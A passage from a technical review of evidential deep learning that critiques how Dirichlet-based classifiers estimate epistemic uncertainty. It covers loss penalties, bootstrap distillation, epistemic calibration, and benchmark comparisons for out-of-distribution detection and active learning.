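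Without a penalty, the expected cross-entropy produced 95% bands far narrower than those of the reference distribution. An entropy penalty with λ = 0.01 widened the bands, but they still differed substantially from the reference at every sample size, especially where there were no training data. With this penalty, the exact optimum has a total concentration of 102 at every familiar input, as if the network had seen 100 labels at each one, but the smallest dataset had only 100 labels across the whole range. The log loss of the mean gave wider bands in the run that Jürgens and colleagues plotted, but the spread it produces varies from run to run.

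They also computed the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They did this at 100 evenly spaced inputs for λ = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The distances were relatively large whether or not there was training data near the input, and changing λ by orders of magnitude made little difference to the pattern.

This last finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because the distance also counts errors in the mean. The reference distribution is centred on the average prediction over all training sets, whereas a learner with one training set can only centre its distribution on its own estimate. If the reference is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a learner with the right width around its own estimate will be 0.80σ away on average, and one with a point mass at the same estimate will be 1.13σ away.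 Complete overconfidence increases the distance by only 41%, so the measure is not very sensitive to width, and the plotted bands are more direct evidence.

### The uncertainty budget

To explain the mismatch, Jürgens and colleagues rewrite the penalised loss as a constrained problem. For each λ there is a limit t such that the same network weights also minimise

$$\sum_i \text{loss}_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\mathrm{KL}\big(Q_i\,\|\,\text{flat}\big)\le t ,$$

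where $Q_i$ is the predicted distribution for training example i. They interpret t as an "uncertainty budget" for the whole training set, and point out that a badly chosen λ makes the budget too small for the uncertainty in the reference distribution.

The name is slightly misleading. A large KL divergence from the flat distribution means a narrow prediction, so t limits the total certainty and guarantees a minimum of uncertainty. But minimising the expected cross-entropy reduces the uncertainty to that minimum, so the designer's choice of λ still largely determines the total uncertainty. The sum covers only training inputs, which may be why the fit was worst in regions without them.

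With the log loss of the mean, the penalty alone determines the total concentration S. If the penalty is very weak, the result is the Beta distribution with the highest entropy for each mean. This gives S = 2 for a mean of 0.5 and S ≈ 9 for a mean of 0.9, regardless of the number of examples. In the sine problem, the network would therefore be least certain where the labels are most random.

The accompanying Theorem 3.4 is weak as stated. For any data source, it guarantees that the predicted distribution differs from the reference for *some* λ ≥ 0 and *some* input x. When λ is zero, the unpenalised expected loss gives a point mass, which already differs from any reference that has spread. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a well-chosen λ would match the reference everywhere. Shen and colleagues argue that their exact optimum, Dir(1 + η/λ), does rule this out, because it differs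 from the reference for every specific λ. The size of the difference still depends on the problem, and for a single coin λ ≈ 1/N makes it small.

### More data, same uncertainty

The reference distribution requires many fresh training sets, which researchers rarely have outside simulations. Shen and colleagues used a simpler test that works on real data. They trained evidential classifiers on samples of increasing size, then measured accuracy and average mutual information on a held-out test set. Accuracy rose with the sample size, while mutual information stayed almost constant. Results were similar on their three artificial clusters.

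They also varied λ and found that the estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed with it, although the randomness of the labels stayed the same. The table shows how large this effect can be at the exact optimum, extending the earlier ten-class example. The label in that example is certain, so both uncertainties should be zero with unlimited data.

| λ | Total concentration | Aleatoric uncertainty (mean entropy) | Epistemic uncertainty (mutual information) |
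|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.49 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.43 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.067 | 0.0038 |
| 0.0001 | 10,010 | 0.0088 | 0.00038 |

The default in these experiments was λ = 0.0001. At this setting, a network close to the optimum would predict almost no epistemic uncertainty about familiar inputs, even after training on a small sample. The main problem is that the predicted uncertainty is just as low when data are scarce, rather than that some remains with unlimited data.

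A Dirichlet network can pass the test if it is trained on a different target. Shen and colleagues trained 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training data, and then trained one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of the classifiers' predictions. They call this *bootstrap distillation*. The network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the dataset grew.

The scale of that uncertainty is another matter. For a coin, two random subsets that each contain 80% of the tosses share most of them, so their frequencies of heads are similar. The variance of the frequency across subsets is

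$$\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{0.8N}\,(1-0.8)=\frac14\cdot\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{N},$$

which makes the standard deviation half that of the reference distribution. The reported uncertainty would shrink at the right rate but be too small by a factor of two. For a coin, one could simply double it, but the right correction for a network is less obvious.

### What retraining cannot reveal

The reference distribution that Jürgens and colleagues use depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser, so two designs trained on the same data have different references. They do not present it as the ground truth. They chose it on practical grounds, because an evidential network extends an ordinary one and its uncertainty should therefore describe how much the ordinary one's predictions would vary.

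The choice of reference is also frequentist. The reference describes how estimates vary across hypothetical datasets, whereas a Bayesian posterior describes what to believe after seeing one particular dataset. The two nearly agree for a fair coin but not for a coin with two heads. Every toss of the two-headed coin gives heads, so the classifier always predicts heads with certainty, and the reference is a point mass even after a single toss. With a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior after one head is Beta(2, 1), which has a standard deviation of 0.24. The Bayesian answer is more sensible here, because one toss can't establish that a coin has two heads.

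Retraining also fails to expose errors that all the networks share. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) makes this point as part of a broader argument that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty, including those from ensembles and Bayesian networks, are "fundamentally incomplete". It splits a model's expected loss into three parts: the randomness of the labels, the *bias* (how far the average prediction is from the truth) and the *variance* (how much individual predictions scatter around that average). Better models or more data could reduce both bias and variance, so both are epistemic, but the usual estimates measure only the variance.

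Bias can even be mistaken for noise. Suppose a regression network learns a mean and a noise variance. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the predicted mean is off by 0.3, the squared errors average 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, so the network learns a noise variance ten times too high. Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with an ensemble of networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, the networks systematically missed the curve, and the ensemble predicted high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty when it should have predicted the opposite.

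Most methods also capture only part of the variance. If D is the training set and γ stands for random choices during training, such as the starting weights, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat y)\big]}_{\text{procedural}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb E_\gamma[\hat y]\big)}_{\text{data}} .$$

An ensemble trained on one dataset measures only the procedural term. For a coin that term is zero, because every member predicts the observed frequency. After ten tosses, an ensemble would therefore show no epistemic uncertainty, even though the reference distribution has a standard deviation of 0.158.

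Jiménez and colleagues extended the reference distribution to cover both terms by training with ten different random starts on each of 20 datasets. An ensemble of ten networks predicted less uncertainty than this reference, as did all the other methods they tested, including ensembles whose members train on resampled data. Some Bayesian methods predicted more uncertainty when data were scarce, but Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to a failure to learn the function.

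They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately. An evidential network's estimate is not a lower bound, because it can also be too large, as it is for the fair coin after 100,000 tosses. An ensemble may miss much of the uncertainty, but the part it measures comes from differences between trained models.

### A defence of the evidential output

Liu and colleagues defend evidential learning by giving its output a different meaning. A full Bayesian prediction averages over the class probabilities p and the network weights w:

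$$P(y\mid x,D)=\iint p_y\,Q(p\mid x,w)\,P(w\mid D)\,dp\,dw .$$

An evidential network uses a single setting of w, so it leaves out uncertainty about w. Liu and colleagues reserve "epistemic" for that uncertainty and call the spread of Q *distributional* uncertainty, as Malinin and Gales did. On this reading, the spread does not have to vanish as data accumulate.

They derive Q from a *tempered* form of Bayes' rule, in which an observed label counts τ = 1/λ times instead of once. Someone still has to choose τ. In their own method, *generalized evidential deep learning*, τ changes with the training epoch t:

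$$\tau_t=\frac{C}{\sum_{i\le t}\mathbb E[S(x_i)]},$$

where C is a constant and the denominator adds up the network's average total concentration as training proceeds. The strength of a label therefore depends on the length of training and on the network's own earlier outputs. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula.

To support their interpretation, Liu and colleagues compared vacuity with the mutual information and variance of the same Dirichlet distributions. All three moved together on handwritten digits and small photographs, and rose in similar ways as the photographs became more corrupted. Ensemble disagreement followed a different trend. However, the agreement between the three scores is almost guaranteed, since each is roughly proportional to 1/S when S is large. It shows that the scores are interchangeable, but not that S measures anything outside the network.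 The ensemble's different trend does support the narrower claim that evidential and ensemble uncertainty are different quantities.

The new name removes the contradiction with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, but it does not explain what the spread describes. The spread would have a clear meaning if it matched how much the true class probabilities vary among inputs that the network treats alike, but the training loss does not make the two match.

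### Is a correct ranking enough?

Many users only need the uncertainties to rank inputs correctly, which can be useful even if the numbers have no absolute meaning. Jürgens and colleagues point out that a correct ranking is enough to flag unfamiliar inputs, and think this probably explains why evidential networks do well at that task.

However, the order can also be wrong among familiar inputs. The optimum under an entropy penalty gives every coin the same vacuity, so we cannot use the ranking to choose which one to toss again. The 2018 penalty can even reverse the order. It can give a fair coin tossed a million times a higher vacuity than one that landed heads in all ten of its tosses, although we know far less about the second coin.

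A ranking also can't show whether collecting more data is worthwhile. Someone who stops collecting labels once the standard deviation drops below 0.02 needs a standard deviation that changes as labels are added.

### Epistemic calibration

Under ordinary calibration, events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) extends this idea to second-order predictions for two classes. A model is *epistemically calibrated* if, among all inputs given the same second-order distribution Q, the share r of positive labels equals the mean m of Q.

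This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Two groups of inputs may have the same mean prediction but different spreads, and each has to be calibrated separately. If the groups are the same size and their labels are positive 60% and 80% of the time, a mean prediction of 0.7 is correct for the two groups together but wrong for each.

Hoarau also expresses the condition in terms of the spread: the average squared error of probabilities drawn from Q must equal the variance of Q. This sounds like a direct test of the reported uncertainty, but expanding the square gives

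$$\mathbb E_{p\sim Q}\big[(r-p)^2\big]=(r-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(Q).$$

The variance appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, which leaves r = m. A distribution with the correct mean therefore satisfies the condition whatever its spread. For a fair coin, Beta(1, 1), Beta(501, 501) and a point mass at 1/2 are all epistemically calibrated, regardless of how many tosses have been observed. The test uses one label per input, so it has the same limitation as losses on single labels.

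Hoarau estimates the error by grouping inputs with similar predictions. On CIFAR-10, split into ten tasks of recognising one class against the rest, random forests had an average error of about 0.04, while ensembles of networks and Monte Carlo dropout had about 0.01. The forests' ordinary calibration error was about 0.03, which is only about 0.001 when squared, so much of their error may come from the grouping. When the trees in a forest disagree in different ways on different inputs, averaging over a group cancels some of the disagreement on the left side of the equation but not in the reported variance. The comparison included no evidential networks, but one with accurate class probabilities could have a low error regardless of its total concentration.

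Hoarau sees epistemic calibration as complementary to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues, who measure bias against the true probability for each input, which nobody observes. Epistemic calibration instead uses the average label frequency among inputs with the same prediction, which can be estimated from held-out data. Hoarau also proves that when a model is epistemically calibrated, the spread provides no information about the label beyond what the mean provides, so a user who has the mean doesn't need the spread to decide which predictions to withhold as most likely to be wrong. Testing the spread requires several labels per input, as in the higher-order calibration of Ahdritz and colleagues.

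## Why do evidential models still spot unfamiliar inputs, and what does better?

Evidential classifiers owe much of their reputation to benchmarks for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. These benchmarks test only whether unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones, so a network can do well even if the size of its scores is meaningless. Training raises the total evidence on familiar inputs, and unfamiliar images tend to get less, which is enough for a usable detector. However, ensembles usually detect unfamiliar inputs better, and an ordinary softmax classifier also did better in two comparisons from 2026.

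### What the benchmarks measure

The standard measure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar images have vacuities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.003 and 0.005. The unfamiliar image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Yet a vacuity of 0.005 indicates almost no ignorance, even when the image is unlike anything in the training data. Multiplying all five scores by 100 would leave the AUROC at 83%.

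Researchers use the same measure for *selective classification*, where the classifier withholds its most uncertain predictions. The AUROC is then the probability that a wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. Shen and colleagues computed the scores for this task from the mean prediction, using either its entropy or its highest class probability. Neither depends on the total concentration S when the mean is fixed, so this benchmark does not measure the second-order part of the prediction.

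### Evidence as energy

Shen and colleagues explain the detection results by comparing evidential classifiers with an *energy-based detector*, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020. The detector is an ordinary classifier with logits $z_k$, and its score for an input is the energy

$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

If the logits define a Dirichlet through $\alpha_k=e^{z_k}$, and $S$ is the sum of the $\alpha_k$, then the energy is $-\ln S$. Vacuity, $K/S$, increases with $-\ln S$, so vacuity and energy rank all inputs identically. Mutual information gives nearly the same ranking when $S$ is large.

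The training methods are also similar. The energy-based detector adds two penalties to the ordinary log loss:

$$\tau\max\big(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}}\big)^2\ \text{ for familiar inputs},\qquad \tau\max\big(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x)\big)^2\ \text{ for unfamiliar ones}.$$

These push the energy below $m_{\text{in}}$ on familiar inputs and above $m_{\text{out}}$ on unfamiliar ones. An evidential loss with an entropy penalty pulls S towards K + 1/λ on familiar inputs. Prior networks also train on unfamiliar inputs, where they pull S towards K. Shen and colleagues therefore match the two methods by setting $m_{\text{in}}=-\ln(1/\lambda)$ and $m_{\text{out}}=-\ln K$. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, the thresholds are −9.2 and −2.3.

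The energy penalty stops once a familiar input's energy is below the threshold, whereas the evidential loss also pushes S back down if it overshoots. But both methods train the model to predict the class while keeping one number high on familiar inputs, and that number need not be interpreted as a count of observations. Shen and colleagues conclude that the Dirichlet is a computational convenience here.

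### Weaker penalties and a simpler loss

If evidential classifiers are in effect detectors, λ is only a setting to tune for detection. Shen and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10 with λ at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and averaged the AUROC over four sets of unfamiliar images. Each reduction in λ improved detection. The best detectors were therefore those with the optimum closest to a point mass, which should also have the lowest reported epistemic uncertainty on familiar images.

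The energy comparison partly explains this. At the optimum, ln S on a familiar input exceeds its value for a flat Dirichlet by ln(1 + 1/(λK)), which for ten classes is 0.69 at λ = 0.1 and 6.9 at λ = 0.0001. A larger difference does not guarantee better detection, because the evidence for unfamiliar images could grow by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. With an exponential output layer and a label that is certain, the logit for the correct class has to reach 2.4 at λ = 0.1 and 9.2 at λ = 0.0001. Perhaps an unfamiliar image that shares a few features with a class can reach the lower target but not the higher one.

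Shen and colleagues also tested whether the Dirichlet loss matters at all. They replaced it with a squared error between the logarithms of the network's outputs and those of a fixed target:

$$\sum_k\Big(\ln\alpha_k-\ln\big(1+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,y_k\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. This loss involves no second-order distribution and no averaging over class probabilities. Its optimum is

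$$\alpha_k=\Big(1+\frac1\lambda\Big)^{\eta_k}.$$

When the label is certain, this is the same as the optimum of the penalised cross-entropy. For a fair coin at λ = 0.0001, it gives about (100, 100) instead of (5001, 5001). For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the mean prediction is 0.9994, which is badly overconfident.

Even so, the networks trained with this loss detected both unfamiliar and ambiguous photographs about as well as the original networks did. The choice of loss also made little difference on the three clusters in the plane. The photograph test is a weak comparison of the two losses, because most images in these collections have a clear label and the two optima then almost coincide. But it shows that a network can match evidential detection without a second-order loss.

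### What controls the evidence elsewhere?

The energy explanation is complete only for prior networks, whose loss sets a target for unfamiliar inputs. Belief matching's loss has no such target and does not require S to be low away from the training data, yet on CIFAR-10 belief matching detected unfamiliar photographs much better than prior networks did.

Extrapolation alone can easily produce low vacuity on unfamiliar inputs. A network with ReLU units is piecewise linear, so along a straight line leading away from the data, each logit eventually changes linearly with distance. If any logit rises, an exponential output layer makes S grow without limit and the vacuity falls towards zero. This may be why belief matching failed on the three clusters, where test points can lie in empty space in any direction. Pixel values have a limited range, so a photograph can't be arbitrarily far from the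 training images.

For photographs, a likely reason for the low evidence is that S partly follows the confidence of the class prediction. Under the rule $\alpha_k=e_k+1$, confident predictions need a lot of evidence, and a highest class probability of $\hat p$ requires

$$S\ge\frac{K-1}{1-\hat p}.$$

A network that is less confident about unfamiliar images can therefore give them less evidence, and it often will.

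Something similar happens in an ordinary softmax classifier, even though its loss does not depend on S. The gradients of the log loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, so under plain gradient descent the average logit tends to stay near its starting value, close to zero. A confident prediction then requires one large logit, which makes S large. For example, with ten classes, a top logit of 9 and nine others at −1 give a probability of 0.9996 and S ≈ 8,100. Halving all the logits gives a probability of 0.94 and S ≈ 95.

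If this account is right, −ln S should also work as a score for a classifier without evidential training. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared the two kinds of classifier on CIFAR-10 with three sets of unfamiliar images: house numbers, 50 CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10, and random noise. The energy of an ordinary classifier had an average AUROC of 88.0%, and the vacuity of an evidential classifier had 85.8%. This suggests that evidential training is not what makes S useful. It does not establish that energy is the better score, because Ray ran each baseline with a single random seed and the evidential network was also the weaker classifier, with 82% accuracy compared with 87%.

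### Copying a crowd of models

*Distillation* gives the evidence a source outside the network's own loss. The first step is to obtain M models, or M variants of one model, that make somewhat different predictions. For each training input $x_i$, this gives M vectors of class probabilities $p^{(1)}(x_i),\dots,p^{(M)}(x_i)$. A Dirichlet network then learns to make these vectors probable, by minimising

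$$-\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ln\mathrm{Dir}\big(p^{(j)}(x_i);\,\alpha(x_i)\big).$$

Up to a constant, this is the forward KL divergence from the models' predictions to the Dirichlet. Suppose the models give the first of two classes an average probability of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Dirichlet with the same mean and variance has S = 0.25/0.01 − 1 = 24. If the standard deviation were 0.01, S would be 2,499. The concentration depends on how much the models disagree, not on a penalty weight.

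The meaning of the resulting uncertainty depends on why the models differ. Shen and colleagues compared three sources of variation:

- *Ensemble distribution distillation* (EnD²) copies 100 networks that differ in their starting weights and in the randomness of training.
- *S2D* trains one network with dropout and copies 100 of its predictions, each made with different units switched off.
- *Bootstrap distillation*, the method from the previous section, copies 100 networks trained on different random subsets of the data.

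EnD² trains all its networks on the same dataset, so it has the same gap as any other ensemble trained that way. The spread in S2D depends on the dropout rate, which the designer chooses. Only the bootstrap varies the data by design, and its uncertainty shrank as the training set grew.

The table compares these methods with four classical ones, using averages over five runs. "Detection" is the AUROC based on mutual information, averaged here over house numbers, clothing, a small version of ImageNet and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. "Errors" is the AUROC for recognising the classifier's mistakes from its highest class probability.

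| Method | Detection, CIFAR-10 | Errors, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Errors, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 94.3 | 90.0 | 88.7 | 82.6 | 54.3 |
| 2018 classifier | 92.9 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 84.9 | 62.9 |
| I-EDL | 89.9 | 90.4 | 88.2 | 86.1 | 55.9 |
| Posterior network | 91.8 | 89.2 | 88.4 | 82.6 | 58.0 |
| EnD² | 93.3 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 85.3 | 65.0 |
| S2D | 87.8 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 84.4 | 61.0 |
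| Bootstrap distillation | 94.9 | 90.2 | 89.4 | 85.7 | 65.4 |

On CIFAR-10, bootstrap distillation detected unfamiliar images only slightly better than belief matching, which trains a single network. Belief matching scored higher on two of the four image sets. S2D came last of the seven methods.

Distillation had a clearer advantage when the familiar images came from CIFAR-100. EnD² scored between 73% and 85% on the four sets using differential entropy, and beat every classical method on all of them. Shen and colleagues report similarly strong results for bootstrap distillation. S2D did poorly here too, and its mutual information scored 32% on corrupted images, well below chance.

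The evidence for selective classification is mixed. Shen and colleagues describe a clear advantage for distillation, but I-EDL had the highest AUROC on both datasets. Each AUROC measures how well a classifier's uncertainty separates its own mistakes from its correct answers, so a classifier that makes many obvious mistakes can have a high AUROC and still be the worse choice. On CIFAR-100, I-EDL misclassified 44% of the images, compared with 35% for bootstrap distillation. Someone who needs reliable answers would probably prefer the distilled network, which is more accurate and has almost as high an AUROC.

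This higher accuracy also makes the detection results harder to interpret. The distilled networks learn the average prediction of 100 models, so they have better class probabilities as well as a better-founded spread. Differential entropy depends on both, and the experiments do not separate their effects. The experiments also omitted an ordinary softmax classifier and the ensemble before distillation, so they do not measure how much detection ability is lost in distillation. Some loss is likely, because the network learns the models' predictions only on training inputs and has to extrapolate how much they would disagree about an unfamiliar image.

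A distilled network predicts as fast as any other Dirichlet network, but training is slow. Shen and colleagues varied the number of bootstrap models from 5 to 100 and found that detection improved with more models, especially on CIFAR-100. Training one network on CIFAR-10 typically takes half an hour on a current data-centre GPU, so training 100 takes about 50 hours before distillation begins.

### Rankings from 2026

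The *probly* developers used their library to compare more than 20 methods under common conditions, including the two baselines missing from the distillation experiments. They trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a pretrained network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. "Near" images resemble the training classes, and "far" images are clearly different. The table gives the AUROC for selected methods, averaged over three runs.

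| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 77.7 | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Ordinary classifier with temperature scaling | 78.8 | 80.3 | 87.4 | 91.9 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 78.3 | 82.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Credal wrapper | 80.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.2 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 68.1 | 79.8 | 89.9 | 93.5 |
| 2018 evidential classifier | 73.5 | 74.3 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
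| Posterior network | 54.7 | 56.4 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The evidential classifier scored below the ordinary one in every column. On ImageNet, it ranked 18th of 24 for near images and 19th for far ones, and the posterior network came last on both. *Temperature scaling*, which only divides an ordinary classifier's logits by one number fitted on held-out data, beat both evidential methods throughout. Natural posterior networks, which the developers tested only on CIFAR-10, scored 26% and 22%. Shen and colleagues had also found them far below chance, so a fault in one implementation is unlikely to explain their failure.

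The *credal wrapper* shows that the choice of score can matter even when the networks stay the same. It takes the ensemble's ten trained networks and records the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives to each class. All class distributions within these limits form a *credal set*, with no weighting by plausibility. The epistemic score is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. Replacing the ensemble's mutual information with this score raised the AUROC for far images on CIFAR-10 from 92.8% to 95.2%.

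*Deep deterministic uncertainty* needs much less computation because it uses one network. It fits a Gaussian to each class's features after training and treats low density as epistemic uncertainty. Unlike in a posterior network, training does not push the features to contract, because the loss does not contain the density. On CIFAR-10 the method came close to the ensemble for near images and beat it for far ones, but on ImageNet it scored lower than the evidential classifier for near images.

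The benchmark also measures selective prediction by averaging accuracy as the classifier withholds more and more of its predictions. On ImageNet, the ensemble reached 93.5%, the ordinary classifier 92.7%, the evidential classifier 90.7% and the posterior network 87.9%. Unlike the AUROC for errors, this score also rises with accuracy on the full test set.

These rankings depend on the settings. The developers generally took hyperparameters from the original papers rather than tuning each method for each task. The evidential classifier used the 2018 loss with the full penalty on CIFAR-10 and 1% of it on ImageNet. It also kept the rule $\alpha_k=e_k+1$, under which a prediction of 0.9 with 1,000 classes needs at least 8,990 units of evidence. A smaller prior constant, as in Re-EDL, might have helped. On ImageNet, all methods started from the weights of an ordinary classifier, which may have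 suited some better than others. The results are strong evidence against using these evidential methods with standard settings, but weaker evidence against other variants.

In Ray's comparison, the evidential classifier ranked tenth of twelve. It scored 84.3% on house numbers and 79.5% on the CIFAR-100 classes, below the ordinary classifier's 85.9% and 82.7%. On random noise it scored 93.7%, better than both the ordinary classifier and an ensemble of five. But the baselines may not have been well trained. The ensemble reached 95% accuracy and the single network of the same design reached 87%, a larger gap than averaging five such networks would normally produce.

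### Choosing what to label

*Active learning* tests epistemic uncertainty more directly than detection does. The model repeatedly selects unlabelled examples, receives their labels and trains again, so a good score should select the examples that improve the model most. In the *probly* benchmark, total uncertainty generally did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty. The most successful strategy was *margin sampling*, which uses only the ordinary class probabilities and selects the examples whose two most probable classes have the closest probabilities.

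On two collections of tabular data, no uncertainty method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most did not even beat an ordinary network with random sampling. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did better, but mainly because they were better classifiers. Even with random sampling, they matched a single network with margin sampling. The researchers suggest that the problem may be the estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the idea of using it, since a strategy cannot be better than the estimate it relies on.

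### Better features

Feature collapse limits every score computed from the class outputs, because no second-order distribution can recover features that training has discarded. Ray's own detector therefore combines features from a middle layer, which respond more to texture, with features from the last layer. It measures how far an input lies from the centre of each class, adjusting for the spread of the features. A small network then combines this distance with two other scores.

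This detector had an average AUROC of 94.8%, compared with 89.7% for the best baseline, which used the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. The comparison is uneven because Ray trained the small network on house numbers and noise, two of the three kinds of unfamiliar image in the test, although the test used different images. But the detector also led on the CIFAR-100 classes, which it had not seen, with 90.8% compared with 87.8% for the ensemble. When Ray trained a closely related version without the house numbers, the average hardly changed.

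Ray also tested *CenterLoss*, a penalty that pulls the features of each class towards their average. It raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the detection average from 94.8% to 93.7%. This fits the idea that tightly packed features lose information about unfamiliar inputs. But the evidence is weak, because Ray compared the two versions with one seed each, and the detection average with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.85 points across five seeds.
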